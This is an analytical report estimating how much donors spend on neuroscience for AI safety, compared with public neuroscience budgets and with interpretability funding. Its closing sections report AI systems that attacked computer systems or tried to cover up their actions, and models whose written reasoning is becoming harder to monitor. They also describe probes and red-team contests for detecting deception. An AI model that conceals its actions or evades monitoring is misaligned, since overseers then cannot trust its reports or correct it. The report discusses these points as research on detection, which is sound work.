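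That is close to what the AI team's salaries would be. If George's team grew steadily from zero to 30 researchers during 2026, each earning $450,000 a year, salaries that year would total about $6.8 million. Computing power would add to this, perhaps a lot. The middle estimates are half the even rate. A programme growing steadily would reach the even rate in about its third year.

The table leaves out a few sums that are small or impossible to classify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2 million to $4 million for human enhancement in 2026, which would add at most $4 million to the wide total even if all of it went to neuroscience. Amaranth's spending on the 2024 roadmap was arguably safety-first, but it was largely staff time and has no published cost. One or two grants of the size the Long-Term Future Fund used to make would not noticeably change either total.

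### Which assumptions matter most

Most of these guesses hardly affect the wide total. With every other row at its middle figure, moving Foresight's from low to high adds $1 million, and moving Amaranth's adds about $9 million. The same change raises the total from $67.1 million to $116.2 million for Astera's neuroscience programme, and from $43.5 million to $136.2 million for its AI programme. The most important unknown is therefore how fast George's team spends its money, and Astera's 2026 tax return should remove much of that uncertainty.

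There is also a good case for excluding George's programme, which mainly employs AI researchers who use findings about the brain but don't produce many themselves. Without it, the middle estimate falls to $36.2 million. If Tsao's programme is also excluded as general neuroscience, the estimate falls to $6.2 million, about a fourteenth of the original figure. No plausible error about Amaranth or Foresight could change the total that much.

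The narrow total depends most on how Enigma is classified. If Amaranth had chosen the project mainly for its safety value, the middle estimate would rise from $1.2 million to $6.2 million. A stricter definition of neuroscience would lower the estimate. About a third of the Foresight projects with published descriptions measure brains or improve the tools for doing so. If those projects received a third of the money, safety-first funding for that kind of research would be about $400,000 a year, less than many laboratories spend.

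### Removing double counting

The table counts each sum once, when it reaches researchers, so it leaves out gifts from one funder to another. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations for Foresight, worth up to $1.11 million, would nearly double the narrow total, from $1.2 million to $2.3 million, but researchers would receive no more money. The table leaves out funding from Protocol Labs, Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital, which Foresight names as funders of its 2026 programme, for the same reason.

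For the same reason, the table leaves out Foresight's endowment for whole brain emulation, the $81.7 million that Astera put into donor-advised funds in 2024, and McCaleb's gifts to Astera.

Including recipients' budgets can also cause double counting. Foresight Institute lists Andrew Payne of E11 Bio among its past grantees, and Amaranth also supports E11. These are separate gifts, but adding E11's own budget to the two funders' grants would count each gift twice.

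The table also excludes Amaranth and Starbloom's investments, which total more than $250 million. Spread over six years, they would add about $42 million a year, nearly half of the middle estimate, but many of the companies they went to have nothing to do with brains or AI.

### What the US government spends on neuroscience

The closest public counterpart to this private money is the BRAIN Initiative, which develops new tools for recording, mapping and controlling brain circuits. Its budget combines ordinary funding from the ten NIH institutes that manage it with a supplement that Congress scheduled in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, the budget peaked at $680 million in 2023 and fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025 as the supplement shrank.

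The initiative's funding recovered to $429 million in 2026. *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), a letter from the president of the Society for Neuroscience, attributes $195 million of that to the supplement and reports a $4 million increase in ordinary funding. Nearly all of the 33% rise therefore came from a scheduled payment, the last before the supplement ended with the fiscal year on 30 September. Unless Congress replaces the supplement, the initiative will have about $234 million in 2027.

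In the spring, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million instead, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. The bill that a House committee approved in June contains no Cures Act money, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary*. The bill would give an extra $62 million to the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, which helps lead the initiative. Even if the institute passed all of that on to the initiative, it would replace less than a third of the loss.

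NIH's overall budget has been more stable. It is $47.2 billion for 2026. The president requested $42.0 billion for 2027, but the House committee rejected the cut and proposed $47.3 billion, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. COSSA expected fiscal year 2027 to begin under a temporary funding measure.

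NIH's neuroscience grants rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, when they made up 28.4% of everything the agency awarded to outside researchers. Mesa (2025) calculated these totals in *Establishing a baseline* by adding up every grant that NIH classifies as neuroscience. The totals include BRAIN Initiative grants in that category, so adding the initiative's budget would count those grants twice.

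The $10.5 billion is a very broad measure. NIH assigns projects to categories with software that searches their descriptions for relevant terms, and a project can belong to several categories. The category definitions range from basic science to clinical and health-services research (NIH, *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)*, 2026), so a trial of a dementia drug could count as neuroscience, as a study of mouse vision does. NIH has since published figures for 2025, but it changed its method for that year to reduce double counting, so some apparent cuts are only changes in accounting (NIH, 2026). The 2024 figure is the last in Mesa's series to use the old method.

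A bigger budget also doesn't guarantee more research in the same year. NIH now pays more of its multiyear grants in full at the start. Suppose a laboratory wins $500,000 a year for five years. If NIH pays yearly, the grant takes $500,000 from this year's budget. If it pays everything at once, the grant takes $2.5 million, and four other laboratories that could have started this year have to wait. In 2025, NIH made over a third fewer neuroscience-related awards than in earlier years, according to The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* (2025).

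The 2026 law stops NIH from increasing the number of these upfront grants beyond the 2025 level, but it doesn't reverse the change. One scientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill* called the legislation "a bad bill" because it would not prevent a repeat of the previous year's chaos. The pace of awards then slowed further. The Association of American Universities found that NIH had made less than half its usual number of awards in fiscal 2026 through February, and the press reports it summarised found little change after that.

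### The ratios

The table compares the two totals with three kinds of neuroscience spending. Each cell gives the middle estimate, followed by the range from low to high.

| Compared with | Narrow total | Wide total |
|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative, 2026 ($429 million) | 0.3% (0.1–0.4%) | 20% (5–40%) |
| All NIH neuroscience grants, 2024 ($10.5 billion) | 0.01% (0.004–0.015%) | 0.8% (0.2–1.7%) |
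| The Allen Institute's brain health programme, average year ($28.6 million) | 4% (1–6%) | 3 times as much (0.8–6 times) |

For every dollar that donors give to neuroscience specifically for AI safety, NIH alone gives about $8,750 to neuroscience of all kinds. If mixed-purpose money is included, NIH gives about $122 for every donor dollar. No reasonable change in the assumptions would make the safety-specific share significant. Even if Enigma counted as safety-first, safety donors would give less than 0.1% of what NIH gives.

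The wide total is much larger relative to the BRAIN Initiative's budget, which is the fairer comparison because both pay largely for tools and basic research. If Astera spends evenly, Tsao's programme alone will equal 14% of the initiative's 2026 budget, and about a quarter of its 2027 budget if Congress doesn't replace the Cures Act money. The share would rise only because public funding fell.

Changes in public budgets are also large compared with these donors' total spending. The BRAIN Initiative's annual budget fell by $359 million between 2023 and 2025, which is about four times the middle estimate of the wide total and 300 times the narrow one. A donor who wanted more brain research of any kind might achieve more by helping to persuade Congress to fund it than by paying for it directly, although Congress wouldn't choose projects for their safety value.

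Private funders are harder to compare. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Simons Foundation both support a lot of neuroscience, but they also fund other sciences, so dividing safety funding by their whole budgets would understate its share of neuroscience spending. The same applies to the Allen Institute, whose six research programmes include immunology and cell science.

One of those six programmes is the Allen Institute's brain health programme on Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and three other diseases, which started in June 2026 with $400 million committed over 14 years. Rice (2026) reports in *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator* that the institute's $200 million comes through the Fund for Science and Technology, the Bezos family promised $100 million, and Amazon's cloud business, NIH and the non-profit EverythingALS together supply the rest. Only about $300 million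 is therefore clearly philanthropic, or $21.4 million a year. This one programme's philanthropic funding is still about 18 times as much as all safety-first neuroscience funding.

NIH's $10.5 billion is only part of what the world spends on neuroscience. In a survey for The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025), 33 neuroscientists reported getting about 60% of their funding from governments. If that percentage held across the field and NIH were the only government funder, total spending would be $17.5 billion. The true total should be higher because other agencies and countries also fund neuroscience, but the survey is too small to support a precise number. Using a world total would make both shares even smaller.

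### Commercial money

Companies that build brain-inspired AI are raising much more than the philanthropic total. Flourish reportedly raised $500 million in June 2026, which is more than the BRAIN Initiative's whole budget for the year and nearly six times the middle estimate of the wide total.

Flourish's funding is commercial, so it belongs in neither total, and it isn't one year's spending. If Flourish spent it over five years, it would spend $100 million a year, as would Astera's AI programme if it spent its money at an even rate. George's team could therefore be about as well funded as a leading commercial competitor, but only if Astera spends as much as it has promised.

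Payments by Jeff Bezos and his family show why it is better to classify funding by purpose than by person. He is an investor in Flourish, and his family is giving $100 million to the Allen Institute for research on brain disease. Neither is philanthropic funding for AI safety, because the investment in Flourish is a commercial investment in AI and the gift is for medicine.

### What safety researchers get for free

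The ratios treat safety-funded neuroscience and general neuroscience as separate, but safety-funded researchers depend heavily on general neuroscience. The BRAIN Initiative's large research consortia have accumulated nearly 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) of genetic, cellular, wiring and activity data, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Much of what Enigma has achieved builds on MICrONS, the map of mouse cortex that began as a US intelligence project.

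Imagine that a safety researcher receives $50,000 to test whether a digital twin resists doctored images. The recordings used to build the twin might have cost NIH $5 million. The narrow total includes only the $50,000, although the project would have been impossible without the recordings. The $5 million still shouldn't count as safety funding, since NIH would have spent it anyway and hundreds of other researchers may use the same recordings.

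The small fraction of public neuroscience research that helps with AI safety could exceed everything safety donors fund. If 0.01% of NIH's neuroscience grant money helped, that would be about $1 million a year, nearly as much as the whole narrow total. If 1% did, it would be $105 million, more than the middle estimate of the wide total. Nobody knows the real percentage, so neither total's share of neuroscience spending can show whether AI safety gets too little neuroscience or enough.

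A safety donor could reasonably conclude that funding additional general recordings is a poor use of scarce money. Two of the BRAIN Initiative's priorities, mapping connections across the brain and studying how the brain controls behaviour, overlap with projects that the 2024 roadmap recommends to safety funders. A donor with $1 million would add less than half a percent to the initiative's budget, but the same sum could pay several people to analyse existing data.

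The argument is weaker where public research has gaps. Existing recordings rarely include brain responses to doctored images, and no public project has fully mapped the circuits behind mammals' social drives. Researchers can't get that information by analysing other data. If it matters for safety, somebody has to pay for new experiments, and a medical agency has no particular reason to prioritise them.

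Free data also takes work to use. The BRAIN Initiative keeps its 12 petabytes in nine unconnected repositories, so anyone who wants to combine a wiring map with recordings of activity may have to learn several systems. John Ngai, who runs the initiative's office, expects the collection to grow to exabytes (thousands of petabytes). The initiative's new ten-year plan would bring the data together through an AI-powered search. Joshua Sanes, a Harvard neurobiologist, doubts that the United States will meet the plan's goals within ten years if current politics continue. Any delay would also affect safety researchers who rely on public data.

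Public research helps AI developers as much as it helps people worried about AI. The same plan makes NeuroAI one of its four priorities and aims to use knowledge of neural circuits to develop better algorithms, which are not necessarily safer. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, questions how much the initiative can add when industry already invests so heavily.

Some of what donors spend on neuroscience for AI safety will also help medicine, just as some of NIH's medical research helps AI safety. If E11 Bio makes brain maps much cheaper, scientists who study Alzheimer's disease will be able to use its methods, whatever Amaranth's reasons for funding it. Foresight's latest round requires grantees to release their code, data and results openly.

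## Comparison with spending on machine interpretability

Interpretability researchers and safety-funded neuroscientists both study the inside of a neural network in the hope of making AI safer, but interpretability researchers have better access to the network they study. With a copy of a model, they can read every weight, switch off any group of units, and run the same input a thousand times. A neuroscientist records a small sample of an animal's neurons and can't reset the animal after a failed experiment. A dollar therefore buys many more experiments in interpretability, but those experiments show how AI models work and reveal little about where human values come from.

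Philanthropic donors spend roughly $38 million a year on interpretability. That is about 31 times the narrow neuroscience total of $1.2 million, but less than half of the wide total of $86 million. Government, company and venture money raises the interpretability figure to about $209 million. These estimates are rough because the largest funders don't publish an interpretability budget.

### Philanthropic grants

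Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

A few identifiable grants set a lower limit on interpretability's share. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025 to Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how structure develops inside a network during training. The second grant is presumably the $1,557,000 listed in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, published under the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* records another $743,500 for work led by Christopher Potts. Together these grants total $4.3 million, or 1.2%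 of the 2025 commitments.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted $28 million of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, mostly by grant title, and found that 68% went to evaluations, which test what AI models can do. Interpretability shared the other 32% with at least five other kinds of work. An equal split would give it about 5%, though its true share is probably higher.

Staff numbers suggest an upper limit on interpretability's share of philanthropic spending on technical AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists ten interpretability groups with 122 staff, about 20% of the roughly 600 people it counts in technical AI safety. These are estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. More than half of the 122 work for companies, so 20% is probably too high for philanthropic spending.

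Schmidt Sciences, the science funder set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, had awarded more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects by July 2025 (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). In 2026 it opened a pilot programme for interpretability, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years. The call doesn't set a number of awards, so the table uses an assumed figure of ten.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for Timaeus in 2025, of which $206,000 was a matching pledge that depended on other donations. It also recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI and $1.01 million for PIBBSS, two organisations with broader research programmes. The high estimate generously counts both grants in full.

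All figures are in millions of dollars, with the range in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Assumptions (middle; low; high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 17.6 (4.3–70.2) | 50.0 (12.0–200.0) | 5%, 1.2% or 20% of commitments |
| Schmidt Sciences | 0.5 (0.1–2.0) | 6.5 (3.0–10.0) | The same shares in 2025; ten awards of $650,000, $300,000 or $1 million in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 0.3 (0.3–2.2) | 0.3 (0.3–2.2) | Timaeus; Timaeus; all three grants. The same amount in 2026 |
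| Total | 18.4 (4.7–74.4) | 56.8 (15.3–212.2) | |

The average for 2025 and 2026 is $37.6 million, with a range of $10 million to $143 million. It is a better guide to yearly spending than the 2026 total because many of the new commitments cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. If a funder paid every grant in two equal yearly installments, its 2026 payments would equal the average of its 2025 and 2026 commitments.

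Staff costs give a rough check on the 2025 figure. About 44 of the 122 people work at universities and non-profits. Assuming each costs $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, the total would be $13 million, reasonably close to the middle estimate of $18.4 million.

The largest uncertainty for 2026 is how much Resolution, a new alignment non-profit that has absorbed Timaeus, will spend on interpretability. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Some of its researchers come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, and the group plans a mix of theory and experiments. If a fifth of the base amount went to interpretability, that would be $21.6 million, more than the middle estimate for all philanthropic interpretability funding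 in 2025.

Resolution's grant is already part of Coefficient Giving's 2026 total, so listing it separately would count it twice. Listing FAR.AI's budget separately would also cause double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names all three funders in the table among its principal supporters.

The table also omits several potentially important donors. Based on figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, other funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, could give about $730 million to AI safety in 2026. If 5% of that went to interpretability, spending would rise by about $36 million. But not every safety funder funds interpretability research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, and none of their titles mentions interpretability.

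### Government, company and venture money

Government spending is the hardest stream to estimate. The UK-led Alignment Project has £27 million, or about $36 million, for alignment research of all kinds. If the money is spent over two years and 5% goes to interpretability, that would be $0.9 million a year. Shares of 1.2% and 20% would give $0.2 million and $3.6 million. These estimates overstate the government's contribution to the project, since companies and foundations supply some of the money, but they leave out public grants to universities and the AI Security Institute's own interpretability staff.

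The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for faster progress on interpretability as much for the sake of adoption as for safety. It warns that the U.S. government and others may not use AI in high-stakes settings if they can't rely on it.

AI companies don't publish budgets for their interpretability teams, but a simple formula gives a rough yearly cost:

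cost = N × s + K

Here N is the number of researchers, s is the yearly cost of each one, and K is the cost of computing.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Cost per researcher | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1.5 million |
| Staff cost | $20 million | $60 million | $180 million |
| Computing | $10 million | $60 million | $360 million |
| Total | $30 million | $120 million | $540 million |

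*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 40 researchers at Anthropic, and the low estimate uses that figure alone. Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team, but the analysis includes it in a different category. Commenters thought the numbers for both companies were low, and one estimated from past revisions that the whole count might be 50% to 100% too low. The middle and high estimates are therefore two and three times the low one.

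The pay figures are assumptions. Astera paid its best-paid engineer about $450,000 in 2024, and leading AI companies probably pay more, partly in shares.

Computing costs are even less certain, and the table sets them at half, the same as, or twice the staff cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one measurement, which covers a single week and includes all kinds of safety work. If a company spent $5 billion a year on research computing, 6% would be $300 million. Interpretability would have to account for a fifth of that to reach the middle estimate of $60 million.

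Investors have also funded interpretability. Goodfire, founded in 2024, raised $50 million in its Series A (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*) and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). If Goodfire spent all $200 million over four years, it would spend $50 million a year. The low estimate of $25 million a year assumes it spends only the first round, over two years, and the high estimate of $100 million a year assumes it spends both rounds over two years.

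Not all of this is safety spending, because Goodfire also develops a commercial platform with its customers. Anthropic's investment in the first round isn't counted twice, because the formula for company teams covers only staff and computing. Eric Schmidt's investment in the second round is separate from Schmidt Sciences' grants.

### How the ratio changes

The table adds the four streams one at a time, using the middle estimates. The last two columns divide the interpretability total by each neuroscience total.

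| Interpretability money included | Yearly total | Compared with narrow neuroscience total | Compared with wide neuroscience total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | $37.6 million | 31 times | 0.4 times |
| Plus government programmes | $38.5 million | 32 times | 0.4 times |
| Plus company teams | $158.5 million | 132 times | 1.8 times |
| Plus venture investment | $208.5 million | 174 times | 2.4 times |

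The first row compares like with like, and it shows that donors give more to interpretability than to neuroscience across the full range of estimates. They give about six times as much using the lowest estimate for interpretability and the highest for neuroscience, and nearly 360 times as much using the highest for interpretability and the lowest for neuroscience.

Under the wide definition, philanthropic neuroscience receives 2.3 times as much as interpretability. The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about one-seventh to 17, and it depends heavily on how Astera's money is counted. Excluding Dileep George's AI programme at Astera lowers the neuroscience total to $36.2 million, almost the same as interpretability's. If all of Astera's mixed-purpose money is excluded, interpretability receives six times as much as neuroscience.

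The wide comparison is also somewhat uneven. Widening the definition adds research on consciousness and medicine to the neuroscience total, but it adds little to the interpretability total because those grants already have AI safety as their main purpose. No known philanthropic funder of interpretability plays a role like Astera's in neuroscience.

Counting commercial money only for interpretability creates the opposite imbalance. The brain-inspired AI company Flourish reportedly raised $500 million, or $125 million a year over four years. Adding that to the wide total for neuroscience gives $211 million a year, almost exactly the same as the interpretability total from all four streams. Flourish has no stated safety purpose, so it doesn't belong in a safety total, but parts of Goodfire's business might not either.

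### Research that belongs to both fields

Some interpretability research borrows heavily from neuroscience. A recent Anthropic study of language models found a "global workspace" inside Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many specialised systems at once. Another Anthropic study examines how concepts of emotion function inside a language model.

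The estimates here classify a project by what it examines, so a study of an AI model counts as interpretability even if its methods come from neuroscience. A donor following the 2024 roadmap could reasonably classify the same study as NeuroAI, since the roadmap proposes applying neuroscience methods to AI models.

If a tenth of philanthropic interpretability funding, or $3.8 million, moved to neuroscience, the narrow neuroscience total would rise from $1.2 million to $5 million, and the ratio of interpretability to neuroscience funding would fall from 31 to about 7. With all four streams included, moving a tenth would reduce the ratio from 174 to about 9.

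Counting part of the narrow total as interpretability instead has an equally large effect. Only about $400,000 of that total pays for measuring brains or improving the tools to measure them. If the other $800,000 counted as interpretability, the ratio would be 96. This is an extreme case, because that $800,000 also covers surveys and simulations. Still, the narrow ratio can be anywhere from 7 to 96 depending on how a few million dollars are classified.

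The wide comparison hardly changes. Moving a tenth of philanthropic interpretability to neuroscience raises neuroscience's lead from 2.3 times to 2.7 times.

### Whether less funding means a better use of the next dollar

A copy of Coefficient Giving's fund page on Longterm Wiki describes choosing causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness matters because the best opportunities usually get funded first, so each extra dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. A common way to express this is to assume that progress grows with the logarithm of funding:

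progress = a ln(x)

Here x is the money a field already receives, and a measures how much good a given percentage increase in funding does. The value of one more dollar is a/x. If a were the same for both fields, an extra dollar would do 31 times as much good in safety-first neuroscience as in philanthropic interpretability. Under the wide definition, the same reasoning would favour interpretability, because neuroscience already receives more money.

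There is no reason to expect a dollar spent on neuroscience to contribute as much to AI safety as a dollar spent on machine interpretability, or the reverse. The value of spending in either field depends on how important the results would be, how likely researchers are to get them, and whether they would arrive in time to affect advanced AI.

Timing alone removes much of neuroscience's advantage. Suppose an interpretability project takes one year and a large neuroscience project takes seven. If advanced AI has a 15% chance of arriving each year, the interpretability project has an 85% chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives and the neuroscience project has a 32% chance, so the interpretability project is 2.7 times as likely to finish in time. If the yearly chance is 30%, the figures are 70% and 8%, and the interpretability project is 8.5 times as likely to finish in time.

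If success in the two fields were equally valuable, interpretability would also have to be about 12 times as tractable in the first case, or 4 times in the second, to outweigh the 31-fold funding gap. Differences that large are quite possible, because interpretability researchers can repeat an experiment in seconds, while neuroscientists have to operate on mice.

This may also be the wrong funding gap to use, because diminishing returns depend on all the money spent on a question, whatever the funder's reason. If 1% of NIH's neuroscience grants help with AI safety, the relevant neuroscience already receives about $106 million a year, including the narrow total. Interpretability receives only about twice that, $209 million from all four streams, so the timing advantage alone would outweigh the gap. If the NIH share is 0.01%, the gap is about 93-fold and neglect is again a strong argument for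 funding neuroscience. That argument is strongest for questions that medical funders have no reason to study.

The logarithmic formula also assumes that small grants buy small amounts of progress. This describes a connectome poorly, since 1% of the budget can't buy 1% of the answer. Interpretability fits the formula better. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), by the funding platform Manifund, describes a $2,500 grant in 2023 that gave the interpretability website Neuronpedia its first funding. DeepMind and Anthropic have since used Neuronpedia's tools. A separate $25,000 grant paid for six months of work by the researcher Joseph Bloom, who released a widely used software library.

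Manifund also gave Timaeus $143,000 in 2023. Manifund calculates that an equivalent stake in a start-up would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. This figure measures Timaeus's later success with donors, not its effect on safety, and Manifund published it while raising money. Still, the examples support one part of the argument from neglect, which is that early money can matter a great deal when a project has no other funder.

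Interpretability may not be limited by money now. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main limit is staff time. If so, some additional funding for interpretability would go toward competing for the same researchers. A neuroscience grant could bring in people who don't yet work on AI safety, but grant-makers would probably need more time to assess a neuroscience proposal than one in a familiar field.

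### What interpretability can do now

The best argument for interpretability is that AI companies already need it. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. People who supervise AI models often read the models' written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

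Researchers therefore want to monitor a model's internal activity directly. One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity as it gives, for example, honest and deceptive answers. The probe can then flag similar activity in new conversations. Another method is the natural language autoencoder, in which Anthropic trains Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Lindsey's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up what they had done. The team can examine what the model was representing when it acted, which may not be clear from its output.

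These methods have serious limits. Schmidt Sciences describes probing as the best current way to detect deceptive behaviour, but adds that nobody has a universal detector or can reliably make a model completely truthful. A probe may miss kinds of deception that were not in its training examples, and a fluent translation of a model's thoughts may be wrong.

Schmidt Sciences also wants applicants to beat methods that don't look inside the model. This is sensible, because a probe adds nothing if another AI system could catch the same lie by reading the conversation. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a contest between "red" and "blue" teams, in which the blue teams have to uncover deceptive behaviour without knowing about it in advance.

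Researchers have also become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes a newer approach that uses lighter tools on specific safety problems. This approach can produce useful warnings sooner, but detecting some bad behaviour offers much weaker assurance than fully explaining why a model behaves well.

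### What neuroscience could add

The case for funding neuroscience is strongest on questions that interpretability can't answer. An engineer who could see every goal inside a model would still have to decide which goals to give it and how to preserve them as it became more capable. If Steven Byrnes is right that innate circuits underlie human kindness, studying them might provide a design that no current AI model contains.

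Interpretability offers nothing comparable on that question, but safety teams already use its results. Neuroscientists have yet to show that a brain-derived reward function makes any AI system safer. The organisations with the most money are also planning for the possibility that superintelligence arrives soon. Resolution believes it could arrive in the next few years, and Coefficient Giving has a team preparing for this. A mouse connectome due at the end of 2029 could easily come too late.

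The neuroscience projects that compete best with interpretability are therefore cheap and quick, such as theoretical work on social instincts or new analyses of existing recordings. They don't require donors to buy microscopes, and a useful idea could reach AI developers within a year or two. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists just one person, Byrnes, under brain-like AGI safety. By that count, hiring a second researcher would double the field, whereas one more interpretability researcher would enlarge that workforce by less than 1%. However, Byrnes now expects diminishing returns from more neuroscience, so even a field this small may not need more of it.
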